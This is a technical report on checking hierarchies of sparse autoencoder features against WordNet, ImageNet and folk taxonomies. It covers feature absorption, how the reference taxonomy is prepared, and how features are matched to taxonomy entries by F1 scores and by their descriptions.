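# Validating feature hierarchies from sparse autoencoders against WordNet and other human taxonomies

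## Feature hierarchies, WordNet and what a comparison is meant to show

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, hoping to break that activity into pieces, called features, that a person can understand. One feature might fire on text about birds and another on text about animals of any kind, and several methods now arrange such features in a hierarchy from general to specific. Researchers commonly check the result by comparing it with a hierarchy that people made, often WordNet, a database of English word meanings. This report calls the hierarchy under test the recovered hierarchy, the human one the reference taxonomy, and any number that measures how well the two match an agreement score.

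### Activations, features and extents

When a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token (a word or part of a word). Vision models produce similar vectors for images. A person learns little from inspecting the numbers one at a time. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents far more concepts than the vector has numbers by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap slightly.

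An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation vector $x$ and computes how strongly each feature fires. The decoder adds up the directions of the firing features to rebuild $x$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Here $\sigma$ turns negative values into zero, and column $i$ of $W_{dec}$ is the direction that feature $i$ contributes to $\hat{x}$. Training balances reconstruction, which requires $\hat{x}$ to be close to $x$, against sparsity, which requires few features to be active on any one input. In a simple version the loss is $\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|f(x)\|_1$, where $\lambda$ sets how strongly activity is penalized. Another popular version, Top-K, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activations. The full set of features is called the dictionary, and it usually has many more entries than $x$ has dimensions. Chanin,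 Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, worked mostly with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features for Google's language model Gemma-2-2B.

A feature's meaning can't be read from its direction alone, so in practice people look at the inputs that activate it most strongly and search for what they have in common. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) formalize this practice in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* by defining a concept as a set of inputs. The extent of feature $i$ is the set of inputs on which it fires, $E_i = \{x : f_i(x) > 0\}$, and the extent of a human concept is the set of inputs to which it applies. Features and taxonomy entries are then both sets of inputs, and one is more specific than another if its extent lies inside the other's, as the extent of *bird* lies inside the extent of *animal*. Under this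 definition, two concepts that happen to apply to exactly the same inputs in a data set count as one.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) uses a small piece of WordNet that makes a good running example. *Organism* is at the top, with *animal* and *plant* below it. *Bird* and *fish* are kinds of animal, and *tree* and *flower* are kinds of plant. An ideal dictionary for this hierarchy would have seven features with nested extents, and a sentence about an owl would activate the features for organism, animal and bird.

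### Splitting and absorption

Trained SAEs depart from this ideal in two well-known ways. One is feature splitting, where several features divide up one concept. A small dictionary may have a single animal feature where a larger one has a bird feature and a fish feature but no animal feature. Zhang and colleagues write this as $E \approx E_1 \cup \dots \cup E_r$, with hardly any overlap between the parts. Chanin and colleagues found a real dictionary with separate features for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and tokens that start with an uppercase "L". They don't see this kind of splitting as necessarily a problem, because the parts are still easy to identify. It matters more for a hierarchy, because the bird and fish features no longer have a parent.

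Feature absorption is harder to notice. The dictionary has an animal feature that fires on fish and on animals in general, but it does not fire on birds; the bird feature fires instead. Sparsity causes this. If $u$ is the direction that marks animals and $v$ is the direction for whatever is particular to birds, text about a bird produces the activation $u + v$. Both features have to fire if one adds $u$ to the reconstruction and the other adds $v$, but a bird feature that adds $u + v$ can fire alone and reconstruct the activation just as well. When $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular and have length one, this lowers the sparsity penalty $\|f\|_1$ from 2 to $\sqrt{2}$, even if training holds every decoder direction at length one.

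Chanin and colleagues showed this in a toy experiment. They made artificial activations from four perpendicular directions, one present 25% of the time and the others 5% each, and trained an SAE with four features on them. When the directions appeared independently, the SAE recovered all four. Then they let the second direction appear only when the first did, as *bird* appears only with *animal*. The first feature stopped firing whenever the second fired, and the second feature's decoder direction became the sum of both directions. The other two features did not change.

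The researchers found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested. In one Gemma SAE, a feature that seems to track "starts with S" does not fire on the token "short", but a feature specific to that word does. Switching off the "short" feature hurt the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After the researchers removed the part of the feature that points along the "starts with S" direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. So the "short" feature also carried the general first-letter information.

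Under full absorption, the extents of the animal and bird features do not overlap, so a method that recovers a hierarchy by looking for nested extents finds no link between them.

### Inferred and imposed hierarchies

A standard SAE produces a flat list of features. To get an inferred hierarchy, a researcher reads parent-child links off the trained dictionary afterwards, usually from which features fire together. The basic rule is that the parent fires whenever the child does. Real features are noisy, so the rule comes with a threshold: feature $p$ counts as a parent of feature $c$ if

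$$\frac{|E_p \cap E_c|}{|E_c|} > \tau.$$

Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, call this activation coverage and show that it produces false parent-child pairs. In one dictionary, a feature with no discernible meaning fired on 20% of tokens, so it counted as a parent of most of the narrower features. In another, a feature for times and days was assigned a child that fires on "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time feature was also weakly active on those words. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, build a graph from the same kind of conditional probability, then remove features with too many links and any redundant links. For example, *organism* links to *animal* and *animal* to *bird*, but *organism* does not link directly to *bird*. They also allow a feature to have several parents.

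An imposed hierarchy is built into the architecture or the training loss. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, attach a small low-level SAE to each high-level feature and run it only if that feature fires, so a corgi feature cannot be active unless the dog feature is. Cao and colleagues also gate each child on its parent, and add a loss that makes the general features reconstruct the input without the specific ones. *TaxoSAE* (2026) goes further, using a loss that aligns features with a particular human taxonomy. Because gating guarantees nested extents, nesting in a gated dictionary is not an empirical finding. The parent and child features may still not mean anything like *animal* and *bird*.

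### WordNet and ImageNet

WordNet began at Princeton University in 1985, when a group of psychologists and linguists set out to build a dictionary on psycholinguistic principles. It groups words into synsets, which are sets of synonyms that each stand for one meaning. *Introduction to WordNet* (Miller, Beckwith and colleagues, 1993) gives the example of "board", which appears in both {board, plank} and {board, committee}. Synset x is a hyponym of synset y, and y is a hypernym of x, if native speakers of English accept a sentence of the form "An x is a (kind of) y". For example, *maple* is a hyponym of *tree*, and *tree* is a hyponym of *plant*. The test relies on speakers' judgements about English sentences, not on what a neural network computes.

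The relation is transitive, so *maple* also lies below *plant*. Two entries form an ancestor pair if one lies anywhere above the other. The organism tree has six direct links and ten ancestor pairs.

Miller and colleagues expected a synset to have "normally a single superordinate", which would make the noun hierarchy a tree, and it mostly is one. Hristov (2025), in *Large Language Models for Lexical Resource Enhancement*, counts 1,421 synsets with two or more hypernyms in WordNet 3.0, which has about 82,000 noun synsets. *Potato* has three hypernyms: starches, root vegetable and solanaceous vegetable (the nightshade family). Some of these extra links are probably errors, but many are reasonable, and every synset below one with several hypernyms has more than one path to the top. WordNet is therefore a directed acyclic graph, and anyone who needs a tree has to cut links. Nava and Wyart, for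 instance, choose the parents that place synsets as deep as possible.

Work on vision models usually uses WordNet through ImageNet, a collection of photographs organised by the WordNet hierarchy. Each image category corresponds to one noun synset, so "crane" the bird and "crane" the machine are separate classes, as *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) points out. The well-known set of 1,000 classes comes from the project's recognition contest. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers chose these classes so that none is an ancestor of another. No photograph in the contest is therefore labelled "animal", and a researcher who wants all the photographs of animals has to pool those from every class below *animal*. For the 2010 contest, Inria's *ImageNet 10K Dataset* page gives a hierarchy of 1,676 nodes, including the 1,000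 classes, in which a node can have up to three parents.

### Three claims

Suppose a recovered hierarchy matches WordNet well. It is tempting to take the match as support for any of these:

- People can read the hierarchy. Someone who looks at the features and links can tell what each feature is about and why it sits where it does.
- The hierarchy agrees with a given taxonomy.
- The hierarchy is the organisation that the model itself has.

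A feature hierarchy can make sense to people and still match WordNet poorly. Grandien and colleagues trained SAEs on CLIP, an image model that learned from pictures paired with text. One hierarchy they recovered places a feature for "pool" above swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards tables. English speakers can understand this grouping, but it would score badly against WordNet, which separates the meanings of a word. Grandien and colleagues attribute the grouping to CLIP's language training, which places things close together if they share a word. If they are right, this hierarchy is probably closer to how CLIP organises pictures than the WordNet arrangement would be.

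*TaxoSAE*, by contrast, includes the taxonomy in its training loss, so agreement with that taxonomy mainly shows that training worked. The taxonomy is also small, with three levels and at most 18 terminal nodes. The agreement could arise whether or not the underlying language model sorts those concepts the same way.

The claim about the model's own organisation concerns the language model rather than the SAE, and it must be made more specific before anyone can test it. Kiho Park and colleagues propose one way to do this. As Nava and Wyart describe it, steering a language model from *bird* towards *fish* should change which kind of animal the model represents without changing the probability that what it represents is an animal. A model that passes this test represents birds and fish as kinds of animal, regardless of what a particular SAE shows.

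Researchers want this claim because the more ambitious uses of a hierarchy depend on it. For monitoring, Chanin and colleagues point out that anyone who relies on a feature to flag bias or deceptive behaviour needs to know that it fires on all the cases. If a deception feature sits above the particular kinds of deception in the model's own organisation, watching it should also catch kinds that nobody thought to list. A hierarchy that merely resembles a human list of deceptions would not justify that expectation. For steering, the right hierarchy could let a person adjust a parent and its children together, whereas a flat dictionary requires finding and changing many features separately. A hierarchy might also reveal new concepts. Zhang and colleagues count a feature's extent as a concept even where humans have no name for it, and a hierarchy that only reproduced WordNet would not include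 such concepts.

An agreement score cannot establish a claim about the model on its own, because it is computed only from the recovered graph and the reference taxonomy. Two identical graphs get the same score even if one came from a careful analysis of the model and the other from training with a loss that rewards matching WordNet.

Taking the features from a real model's activations doesn't help much either, because much of WordNet's structure is already present in word statistics. Nava and Wyart found that words closer together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text more often. They built word vectors from these co-occurrence counts alone and looked at the main directions of variation among the seven words of the organism tree. The second direction separated animals from plants, and the third and fourth separated birds from fish and trees from flowers. The vectors that Gemma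 2B uses to score its output words showed much the same pattern. They conclude that such geometry need not come from any mechanism specific to hierarchy. Gemma could still have such a mechanism, but we would expect agreement with WordNet either way.

Disagreement with a human taxonomy is no easier to interpret than agreement. Zhang and colleagues tested 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B on nested spelling concepts ("starts with st" lies inside "starts with s") and matched each concept to a feature. Of 58,104 nested pairs, only 0.8% stayed strictly nested among the matched features. "Starts with tw", for example, fell under the feature for *w*. Yet the SAEs contained plenty of hierarchy that the spelling labels did not describe. When the researchers ignored the human labels and looked for features whose extents lay mostly inside another's, 70% of the pairs with a reasonably specific parent were genuine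 cases of a general concept above a narrower one, such as news media above Reuters and CNN.

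## Choosing and preparing the reference taxonomy

The same dictionary can match one reference taxonomy well and another badly, so researchers have to decide early which taxonomy the features should match, and why. The chosen taxonomy then needs a fair amount of preparation, and each step removes something from it.

### Which taxonomy

WordNet's nouns are the usual choice for language models because they cover so many concepts. *Dynamic semantic networks for exploration of creative thinking* (Georgiev and Georgiev, 2025) reports 158,441 nouns and 82,192 noun meanings in version 3.1. This coverage lets a researcher test whether a bird feature sits below an animal feature, and do the same for furniture or diseases. But the hierarchy can only be used to test kind-of links between nouns. Verbs, adjectives and adverbs are in separate networks with few links to the nouns, so no entry could be the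 parent of *bird*, *fly* and *feathered* together, although a language model might easily have a feature that fires on all three. WordNet also supplies very little text, so a researcher has to find passages in which each meaning occurs before comparing any extents.

ImageNet does come with inputs, and their labels directly give the set of photographs in each category. But it can only test categories of things that people photograph, and about 120 of the contest's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so dogs weigh heavily in a score averaged over classes. Each photograph also has just one label, so if a photograph labelled "beagle" shows the dog lying on a sofa, a sofa feature that fires looks like a mistake.

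A scientific classification of organisms is a true tree, since each species belongs to one genus and each genus to one family. It is a good reference for testing whether a model has learned biology. For a model trained on ordinary text, however, this test conflates knowledge of biology with knowledge of how ordinary people sort animals, which differs somewhat from how biologists do. *Evolution and Devolution of Knowledge* (Atran, Medin and Ross, 2002) summarises studies in which Menominee, Maya and other American participants sorted local species into piles, and the researchers built a taxonomy from each group's piles. The correlation with evolutionary taxonomy averaged 0.75 at the level of kinds such as dog or oak, but only about 0.5 once higher levels were included. The Itza' Maya, for example, put bats with birds. A feature hierarchy that did the same might accurately reflect how people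 group animals, even though it would be wrong as biology.

For models trained on protein sequences, the natural reference is the Gene Ontology, a vocabulary that biologists use to describe what genes and their products do. It has separate hierarchies for molecular functions, biological processes and parts of the cell. Terms often have several parents. Some links mean "part of" rather than "kind of", so a researcher interested in kinds should drop those links first. A feature that fires on proteins without the matching term may still be right, because a missing annotation often means only that nobody has studied the protein yet.

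Spelling labels avoid most of these problems. A short script can compute exactly which words start with "s" and which start with "st", with no need for annotators or a choice between word senses. Spelling is therefore a good test of whether a method can recover nesting that certainly exists in the labels, though it can't test anything about meaning. Even though the labels are nested, the model might represent "st" without representing it as a special case of "s".

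### A worked example

In May 2026, Nava and Wyart published an unusually explicit procedure for preparing WordNet. They needed nouns with both word counts from Wikipedia and a single output vector in Gemma 2B.

Nava and Wyart first drop phrases, hyphenated words and anything with a digit, then keep only the nouns that match a single token in Gemma's vocabulary. This leaves 17,566 words, about 11% of WordNet's nouns. Most are probably fairly common, because tokenizers reserve whole tokens for common strings. The filter removes most specialised terms, as well as phrases such as *root vegetable* and *domestic animal*, which WordNet often uses for its intermediate levels. A test of an SAE could include names that span several tokens. Nava and Wyart do this in a separate check on activations inside the model, where they use names such as "Sea Turtle" and take the activation at the last token,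 by which point the model has processed the whole name.

The next step is to choose one meaning per word; *horse* alone has five by Georgiev and Georgiev's count. Nava and Wyart score each pairing of a word $\ell$ with a synset $s$ by

$$\text{monosemy}(\ell, s) = \frac{\text{count}(\ell, s)}{\sum_{s'} \text{count}(\ell, s')},$$

where the counts are WordNet's own figures for how often the word occurs in each meaning, including its meanings as a verb or adjective. A word with nine recorded uses in one meaning and one in another would score 0.9 and 0.1. For each synset they keep the highest-scoring word, break ties by general word frequency, and drop the synset if there is no clear winner. The result is 11,735 pairs of one synset and one word, roughly a seventh of WordNet's noun meanings.

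This gives every word an unambiguous label, but the words themselves are still ambiguous. *Plant* in the running example can also mean a factory, and Gemma has one output vector for both meanings. An SAE feature fires on words in context, so it can fire for one meaning and not the other. To test SAE features, the reference therefore needs text labelled by meaning. Otherwise, a plant feature that correctly doesn't fire on factories will seem to miss many of its cases.

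The next step is to choose one parent for each noun meaning. WordNet 3.1 has 84,505 links between noun meanings, and a tree with the same entries would have 82,191, so only about 2,300 links have to be removed. Nava and Wyart's rule is to keep the deepest parent and settle ties alphabetically. *Dog* has two parents in WordNet 3.0, *canine* and *domestic animal*. The rule keeps *canine* because the route through it is longer, with *carnivore*, *mammal* and *vertebrate* along the way. A feature for domestic animals that sits above a dog feature would then count as an error, even though the original WordNet has that link. It's hard to see why depth should determine the parent, since a chain's length depends on how many steps lexicographers entered, and they entered a lot of them for animals.

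A tree helps if the agreement score uses distances, because it has only one route between any two entries. When entries can have several parents, the shortest route between two of them may not pass through their lowest common ancestor. In Georgiev and Georgiev's example, *workspace* and *yellow* are 12 steps apart by the shortest route and 14 through their lowest common ancestor.

Nava and Wyart finally remove every entry that failed the word filters and attach each remaining entry to its nearest remaining ancestor. In the full WordNet, *bird* is below *vertebrate*, which is below *chordate*, which is below *animal*. If the two middle entries are removed, *bird* is directly below *animal*, as in the running example. This contraction preserves the tree's ancestor pairs among the remaining entries, but a direct link can now stand for one or several original steps. A score based on direct links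 is therefore more sensitive to which words happened to be single tokens than a score based on ancestor pairs.

For their main tests, they also sampled only perfectly symmetric pieces of the hierarchy, with two children per entry and 15 entries in all, because their theory concerns symmetric trees. This restriction is unnecessary for an SAE. But it is worth copying their check of how word co-occurrence falls off with distance, which found the same pattern in the original graph and the contracted tree. If an agreement score changes a lot between the graph and the tree, it partly reflects how the taxonomy was prepared.

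### Faults in WordNet

WordNet began as a dictionary, and other researchers later used its nouns as a catalogue of kinds of thing. It isn't a very clean one. Ontologists who checked version 1.6 with a method called OntoClean found links that mix types with roles. A person can't stop being a person, so *person* is a type; a student can graduate, so *student* is a role. On this view a role should never be the parent of a type, but WordNet puts *person* under *causal agent* as well as under *organism*. (The depth rule happens to fix this case, because the route through *organism* is longer.)

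Roles also appear as siblings of types. WordNet listed *chordate* and *larva* directly below *animal*, alongside *prey*, *captive* and *work animal*. A horse can be both a chordate and a work animal, so a scoring method that treats siblings as mutually exclusive would penalise accurate features. The same check found individuals mixed in with kinds, such as Bach listed with *songwriter* under *composer*. Later versions of WordNet mark such individuals as instances, and it is sensible to leave them out unless the comparison is meant to cover them.

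Every noun meaning in WordNet is below *entity*, which divides into *physical entity*, *abstraction* and *thing*. Including *entity* adds 82,191 ancestor pairs, and a feature that fires on nearly everything could satisfy all of them. Most researchers would lose nothing by removing the top few levels of the hierarchy.

Depth is also a poor guide to how general an entry is. In WordNet 3.0, *dog* is 13 steps below *entity* by the longest route and *chair* is 9, but few people would call either of these everyday words more specific than the other.

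### The levels people use

WordNet's chain of categories above *dog* includes *placental*, which many English speakers never use. Psychologists who have studied which levels people use don't entirely agree.

For *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (1976), Rosch, Mervis and colleagues asked 200 students to list attributes of objects named at three levels, such as furniture, chair and kitchen chair. Twenty students saw each name, and an attribute counted if at least six of them listed it. *Furniture* got 3 attributes, tables, lamps and chairs averaged 9, and narrower kinds such as kitchen chairs averaged 10.3. Most of the increase comes between *furniture* and *chair*. The researchers called the level just after such a jump the basic level. It is the most general level at which members of a category have a lot in common.

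Based on anthropologists' work on plant names, Rosch and colleagues expected the basic level for living things to be that of *maple* and *trout*, but they found it was that of *tree*, *fish* and *bird*. *Bird* had 11 attributes, while *cardinal*, *eagle* and *sparrow* averaged only 14.7. They left open whether a fish expert would have known enough about trout for the basic level to be *trout* instead of *fish*.

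Atran, Estin and colleagues (1997), in *Generic Species and Basic Levels*, instead measured inference, such as whether people think a biological property of one kind of oak can safely be attributed to all oaks, or to all trees. The level of *oak* and *robin* mattered most, both for people raised in Michigan and for Itzaj Maya in the Guatemalan rainforest. Familiarity with nature had a secondary effect. The researchers explain this by proposing that people assume each such kind has a hidden essence, whether or not they know much about it. The level that looks basic therefore depends on whether people are asked to describe things or to draw conclusions about them, so there is no single level at which an SAE's features ought to be concentrated.

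Training text may matter here too. Atran and colleagues (2002) also found that in the *Oxford English Dictionary*'s quotations, use of *tree* fell by 26% after the nineteenth century, while use of words for particular kinds, such as *oak*, fell by 50%. If modern writing has changed in the same way, a sparse autoencoder with a tree feature but no beech feature may simply reflect the model's training text. Reporting agreement separately for everyday and expert entries would make this effect easier to see.

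### Do people's own categories form a tree?

So far we have assumed that human knowledge is a tree and that WordNet records it imperfectly. The best-known evidence for a tree comes from Kemp and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Structured Statistical Models of Inductive Reasoning*. They used people's ratings of 50 mammals on 85 features, such as "is gray" and "lives in water", to find the best-fitting tree and the best-fitting two-dimensional map. Then they tested which better predicted people's judgements about new properties. A typical question was how strongly the fact that cows and chimps need biotin to make haemoglobin suggests that horses need it too.

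To get predictions from a tree or a map, Kemp and Tenenbaum assume that animals close together in it tend to share properties:

$$y \sim N(0, K), \qquad f_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y_i > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

$f_i$ indicates whether animal $i$ has the property, and $K_{ij}$ is larger the closer $i$ and $j$ are. Exceptions are possible but unlikely. The comparison also includes a strict tree model, in which a property can only follow a single cut through the tree, and a model with no tree or map that uses the similarity of the ratings directly. The table gives the correlation between predictions and human judgements for each type of conclusion.

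| Model | Horses | All mammals (three premises) | Foxes | Elephants | All mammals (two premises) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Two-dimensional map | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Strict tree | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Ratings only | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

The tree does best overall, but most of its lead over the map comes from one column, where the results depend on people's preference for varied evidence. For example, people think a property shared by squirrels, gorillas and seals is likely to hold for all mammals. A flat map has to place primates somewhere between rodents and hoofed animals, which makes those three species look less varied than people think they are. The strict tree does badly on the same questions. This is a drawback of using a taxonomy as a reference, because a taxonomy is more like the strict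 tree, in that each category is a whole branch with no exceptions.

Kemp and Tenenbaum don't claim that all knowledge is a tree. When they asked 20 people to reason about artefacts buried under nine American cities, a map fit the answers better than a tree on all three sets of questions. Even for animals, the right structure depends on the property. A disease that bears have might be more likely in salmon than in moose, because bears eat salmon. A related method finds a tree for animals and a ring for colours, but Lake, Lawrence and Tenenbaum (2016) point out that it has to choose from a list of forms supplied in advance. A tree can be the best fit on that list and still leave out a lot of the structure.

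McClelland, Sadeghi and Saxe argue in *A Critique of Pure Hierarchy* that this happened with the mammals. In the same ratings, the weasel is similar to small mammals such as the squirrel and almost as similar to the fox and other predators. A tree has to put it in one place, and Kemp and Tenenbaum's tree puts it with the small mammals, far from the fox.

They also show why hierarchical clustering, the usual way of finding a hierarchy, would not reveal the problem. In one example, there are two mammals and two birds, with one predator and one prey animal in each pair, so predator status cuts across the division between mammals and birds. In a second example, one property separates the two mammals and an unrelated one separates the two birds, which is a genuine hierarchy. Hierarchical clustering produces the same tree for both. Singular value decomposition, which breaks a table of animals and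 properties into independent dimensions, distinguishes them by finding one predator dimension spanning all four animals in the first case and two separate dimensions in the second. The same caution applies to the folk taxonomies of the Maya and Menominee, since the researchers built those by clustering, which always returns a tree.

McClelland and colleagues used a sparse version of this analysis on the real mammal data. The first three dimensions separated aquatic from land animals, predators from prey, and large from small animals. The killer whale and the blue whale are together on the first dimension but near opposite ends of the second.

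People may still ignore the cross-cutting information when they reason, and Kemp and Tenenbaum's results give that idea some support. McClelland and colleagues cite experiments by Jeremy Glick that go against it. When the animals included the rat, the fox and the weasel, people's judgements about shared biological properties did not fit the tree well. People also rated a mammal and a bird as more similar if the two were alike in size or ferocity, which a tree with separate branches for birds and mammals can't represent. We can't infer from Glick's results how often the tree fails, because one would expect it to fail for the rat, fox and weasel. But the results do make it hard to maintain that people's knowledge of animals is only a tree.

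A weasel feature might sit below both a small-mammal feature and a predator feature. Both links would reasonably reflect human knowledge, but one would count as wrong if the reference taxonomy allowed only one parent per entry. To guard against this, a researcher can also label the same inputs with properties such as predator, aquatic and large, and check features that don't match WordNet against those labels before treating them as errors.

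## Matching features to taxonomy entries

SAE features are numbered rather than named, so researchers must decide which features represent *bird* and *animal* before they can check whether the first sits below the second. A mistake at this step affects every later score, because a correct hierarchy looks wrong if the wrong feature stands for *bird*. Researchers match features to taxonomy entries either by comparing their extents (the inputs that activate the feature and the things the entry covers) or by naming the features and looking up those names in the taxonomy.

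### Matching by extent

This route needs inputs that people have already labelled. Let $C$ be the set of inputs labelled with the entry and $E_i$, as before, the extent of feature $i$. Precision is the share of the feature's firings that fall on labelled inputs, recall is the share of labelled inputs on which it fires, and F1 is high only if both are:

$$P = \frac{|E_i \cap C|}{|E_i|}, \qquad R = \frac{|E_i \cap C|}{|C|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

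The simplest rule matches each entry to the feature with the highest F1 score. Accuracy wouldn't work because, if few photographs show birds, a feature that never fires classifies nearly all of them correctly.

Suppose a test set contains 100 photographs of birds among many others, and the dictionary has three features, A, B and C. Every bird photograph that activates C also activates A.

| | Birds | Non-birds | Precision | Recall | F1 |
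|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 60 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Feature B | 35 (none shared with A) | 5 | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Feature C | 55 (all shared with A) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| A or B fires | 95 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| A or C fires | 60 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

One-to-one matching matches only A and gives a score of 0.75, although A and B together identify birds almost perfectly. This method therefore understates what a dictionary with split features contains.

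F1 also depends on how strongly a feature must be active to count as firing. A feature that is above zero on 90 of the birds and 60 other photographs has an F1 of 0.72. If a higher threshold leaves 70 birds and 10 others, F1 rises to 0.78, but recall becomes very low if the threshold is too high. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering concepts from model activations, tries nine thresholds for each feature and keeps the best result. It makes sense to use the same threshold when inferring parent-child links, since those depend on the same extents.

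In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) keep the threshold at zero, so any positive activation counts as firing. They trained SAEs on an image model with different limits on how many features could be active at once. For each class, they measured the F1 of the best feature relative to that of a classifier trained directly on the model's activations. As the average number of active features rose from 8 to 256 per image patch, this relative F1 fell from 58% to 48% for Top-K SAEs and from 52% to 28% for SAEs with a simple sparsity penalty. Counting weak activations as firing may explain part of the drop, but the SAEs also learned different features at different sparsity levels.

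Their photographs have a label for every pixel, so they can check whether a feature fires on the object or on its surroundings, which deals with the earlier problem of the beagle on the sofa. But they compute the F1 for each class only over photographs that contain the class, so a bird feature's score would not drop if it also fired on aeroplanes in photographs without birds. For a comparison with a taxonomy, the test set should include many inputs from neighbouring entries.

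### Grouping split features

In June 2026, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, published a greedy procedure for building groups like "A or B":

1. Mark every photograph labelled with the concept as uncovered.
2. Find the feature whose firings best match the uncovered photographs.
3. Add it to the group, which fires if any of its members fires (logical OR).
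4. Keep as uncovered only the photographs that were uncovered before AND on which the new feature does NOT fire.
5. Repeat until another feature no longer improves the group's F1, or the group reaches its size limit.

For step 2 they recommend a variant of F1 that favours precision, because other members can make up for a feature's low recall:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)PR}{\beta^2P+R}, \qquad \beta = 0.5.$$

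In the bird example, the procedure picks A first, which leaves 40 birds uncovered. Feature B fires on 35 of them and C fires on none, so it picks B next. Taking the two features with the highest individual F1 would instead give A and C, which together are no better than A alone.

Klotz and colleagues tried this on CUB, a collection of bird photographs with 312 annotated attributes such as bill shape, and on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 object categories. With a limit of 20 features per group, half of the bird attributes needed no more than five. The greedy method did much better than the naive one for big groups. In one type of SAE trained on COCO, groups of ten features chosen by individual F1 scored 0.08 with a dictionary of 256 features and 0.16 with 2,048, while the greedy method scored 0.34 and 0.40 (all scores are F1 minus the F1 of an untrained SAE). The naive score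 falls as groups grow because each extra feature adds its own false positives.

The procedure uses AND and NOT only to track what the group has covered, so it can't narrow a feature that is too broad. To do that, Zhang and colleagues require several features to fire at once. In a test on ten ImageNet classes, requiring five features together raised F1 for the tench, a kind of fish, from 0.446 to 0.768. In very sparse dictionaries the same approach usually lowered F1, probably because the features covered different parts of the concept. A researcher can try both kinds of group, but doing so makes held-out data even more necessary.

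*ESSI* (2026) instead trains a classifier that gives each feature a weight, and looks for the smallest number of features, up to 64, needed to reach 95% of the accuracy of a classifier using all of them. This is more flexible, but a weighted sum of dozens of features has no obvious place in a hierarchy.

Grouping can also produce nesting that is not evidence of a hierarchy in the dictionary. If no single feature covers animals, the greedy procedure may build an animal group from the bird feature, the fish feature and so on, and the bird feature then lies inside the animal group by construction. It is safer to score single-feature matches and groups separately, and to leave out any link whose child is a member of the parent's group.

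### A test on edited photographs

A feature can match a label for the wrong reason. In one dictionary, the four photographs that most strongly activated the best feature for COCO's "sports ball" were all tennis scenes, and one of them showed no ball. To catch such cases, Klotz and colleagues used an image-editing model to make pairs of photographs that differ in one concept. The bird pairs change one attribute, for example from a plain breast to a spotted one, and the COCO pairs remove an object. After checking the pairs, they had 2,933 bird pairs covering 43 attributes and 2,534 COCO pairs covering 79 categories.

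For each bird pair, the group matched to the new attribute scores 1 if it switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if it doesn't change. The group matched to the old attribute is scored the same way. The final score is the new attribute's average over all pairs minus the old attribute's average. A perfect score would be 2 for birds and 1 for COCO, where the edits only remove things.

Untrained SAEs scored close to zero on both sets, and trained ones scored clearly higher. But F1 did not reliably predict this score. For Top-K SAEs on the bird photographs, F1 rose with dictionary size up to 2,048 features, while the score on edited pairs peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. Across the COCO dictionaries, the F1 of the groups had almost no correlation with the score on edited pairs.

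The matched groups also changed state for attributes that the edit should have left alone, in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for COCO. Klotz and colleagues consider this low, but it seems high for features meant to represent taxonomy entries. Imperfect edits probably explain some of it, since reviewers in a blind recheck rejected 10.7% of the bird pairs that had passed the automatic filter. A test of kinds rather than attributes should use pairs in which, say, a trout replaces a salmon and nothing else changes.

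### Matching by name

The other method doesn't need labelled inputs. A person or a language model describes the feature based on the inputs that activate it most strongly, and then someone looks for a taxonomy entry that matches the description.

A feature's description may be too broad. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature that fires on "Tom", but only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the data follows "Hello", the description will leave out this condition, and a test on the same data won't reveal the omission. In an informal check, about half of the descriptions were almost perfect and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

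*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports the opposite problem, with an average precision of 0.85 but a recall of only 0.64, because descriptions based on the strongest examples missed weaker ones. Both findings can hold because the result depends heavily on the test inputs. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write a rule for the feature that best covered words starting with "b". The rule scored 0.93 on a held-out sample but had an F1 of only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. A sample with equal numbers from each group hardly penalises a rule for being too broad.

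The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) treats a feature's description as a hypothesis to test on new inputs. These include hard negatives, which resemble inputs that activate the feature but shouldn't activate it themselves.

Even an accurate description may fit many features. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) found that 82.1% of 722 features that experts had described by hand shared their description with at least one other feature. "Plural nouns" described 101 of them. These came from 18 layers of two language models, so no single dictionary would contain them all, but the figure shows that a short description often doesn't identify a single feature. McCann suggests giving a judge the description and two texts, one that activates the feature and one that activates a similar feature, and asking which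 text activates the described feature. If the description fits both features equally well, the judge will be right only about half the time.

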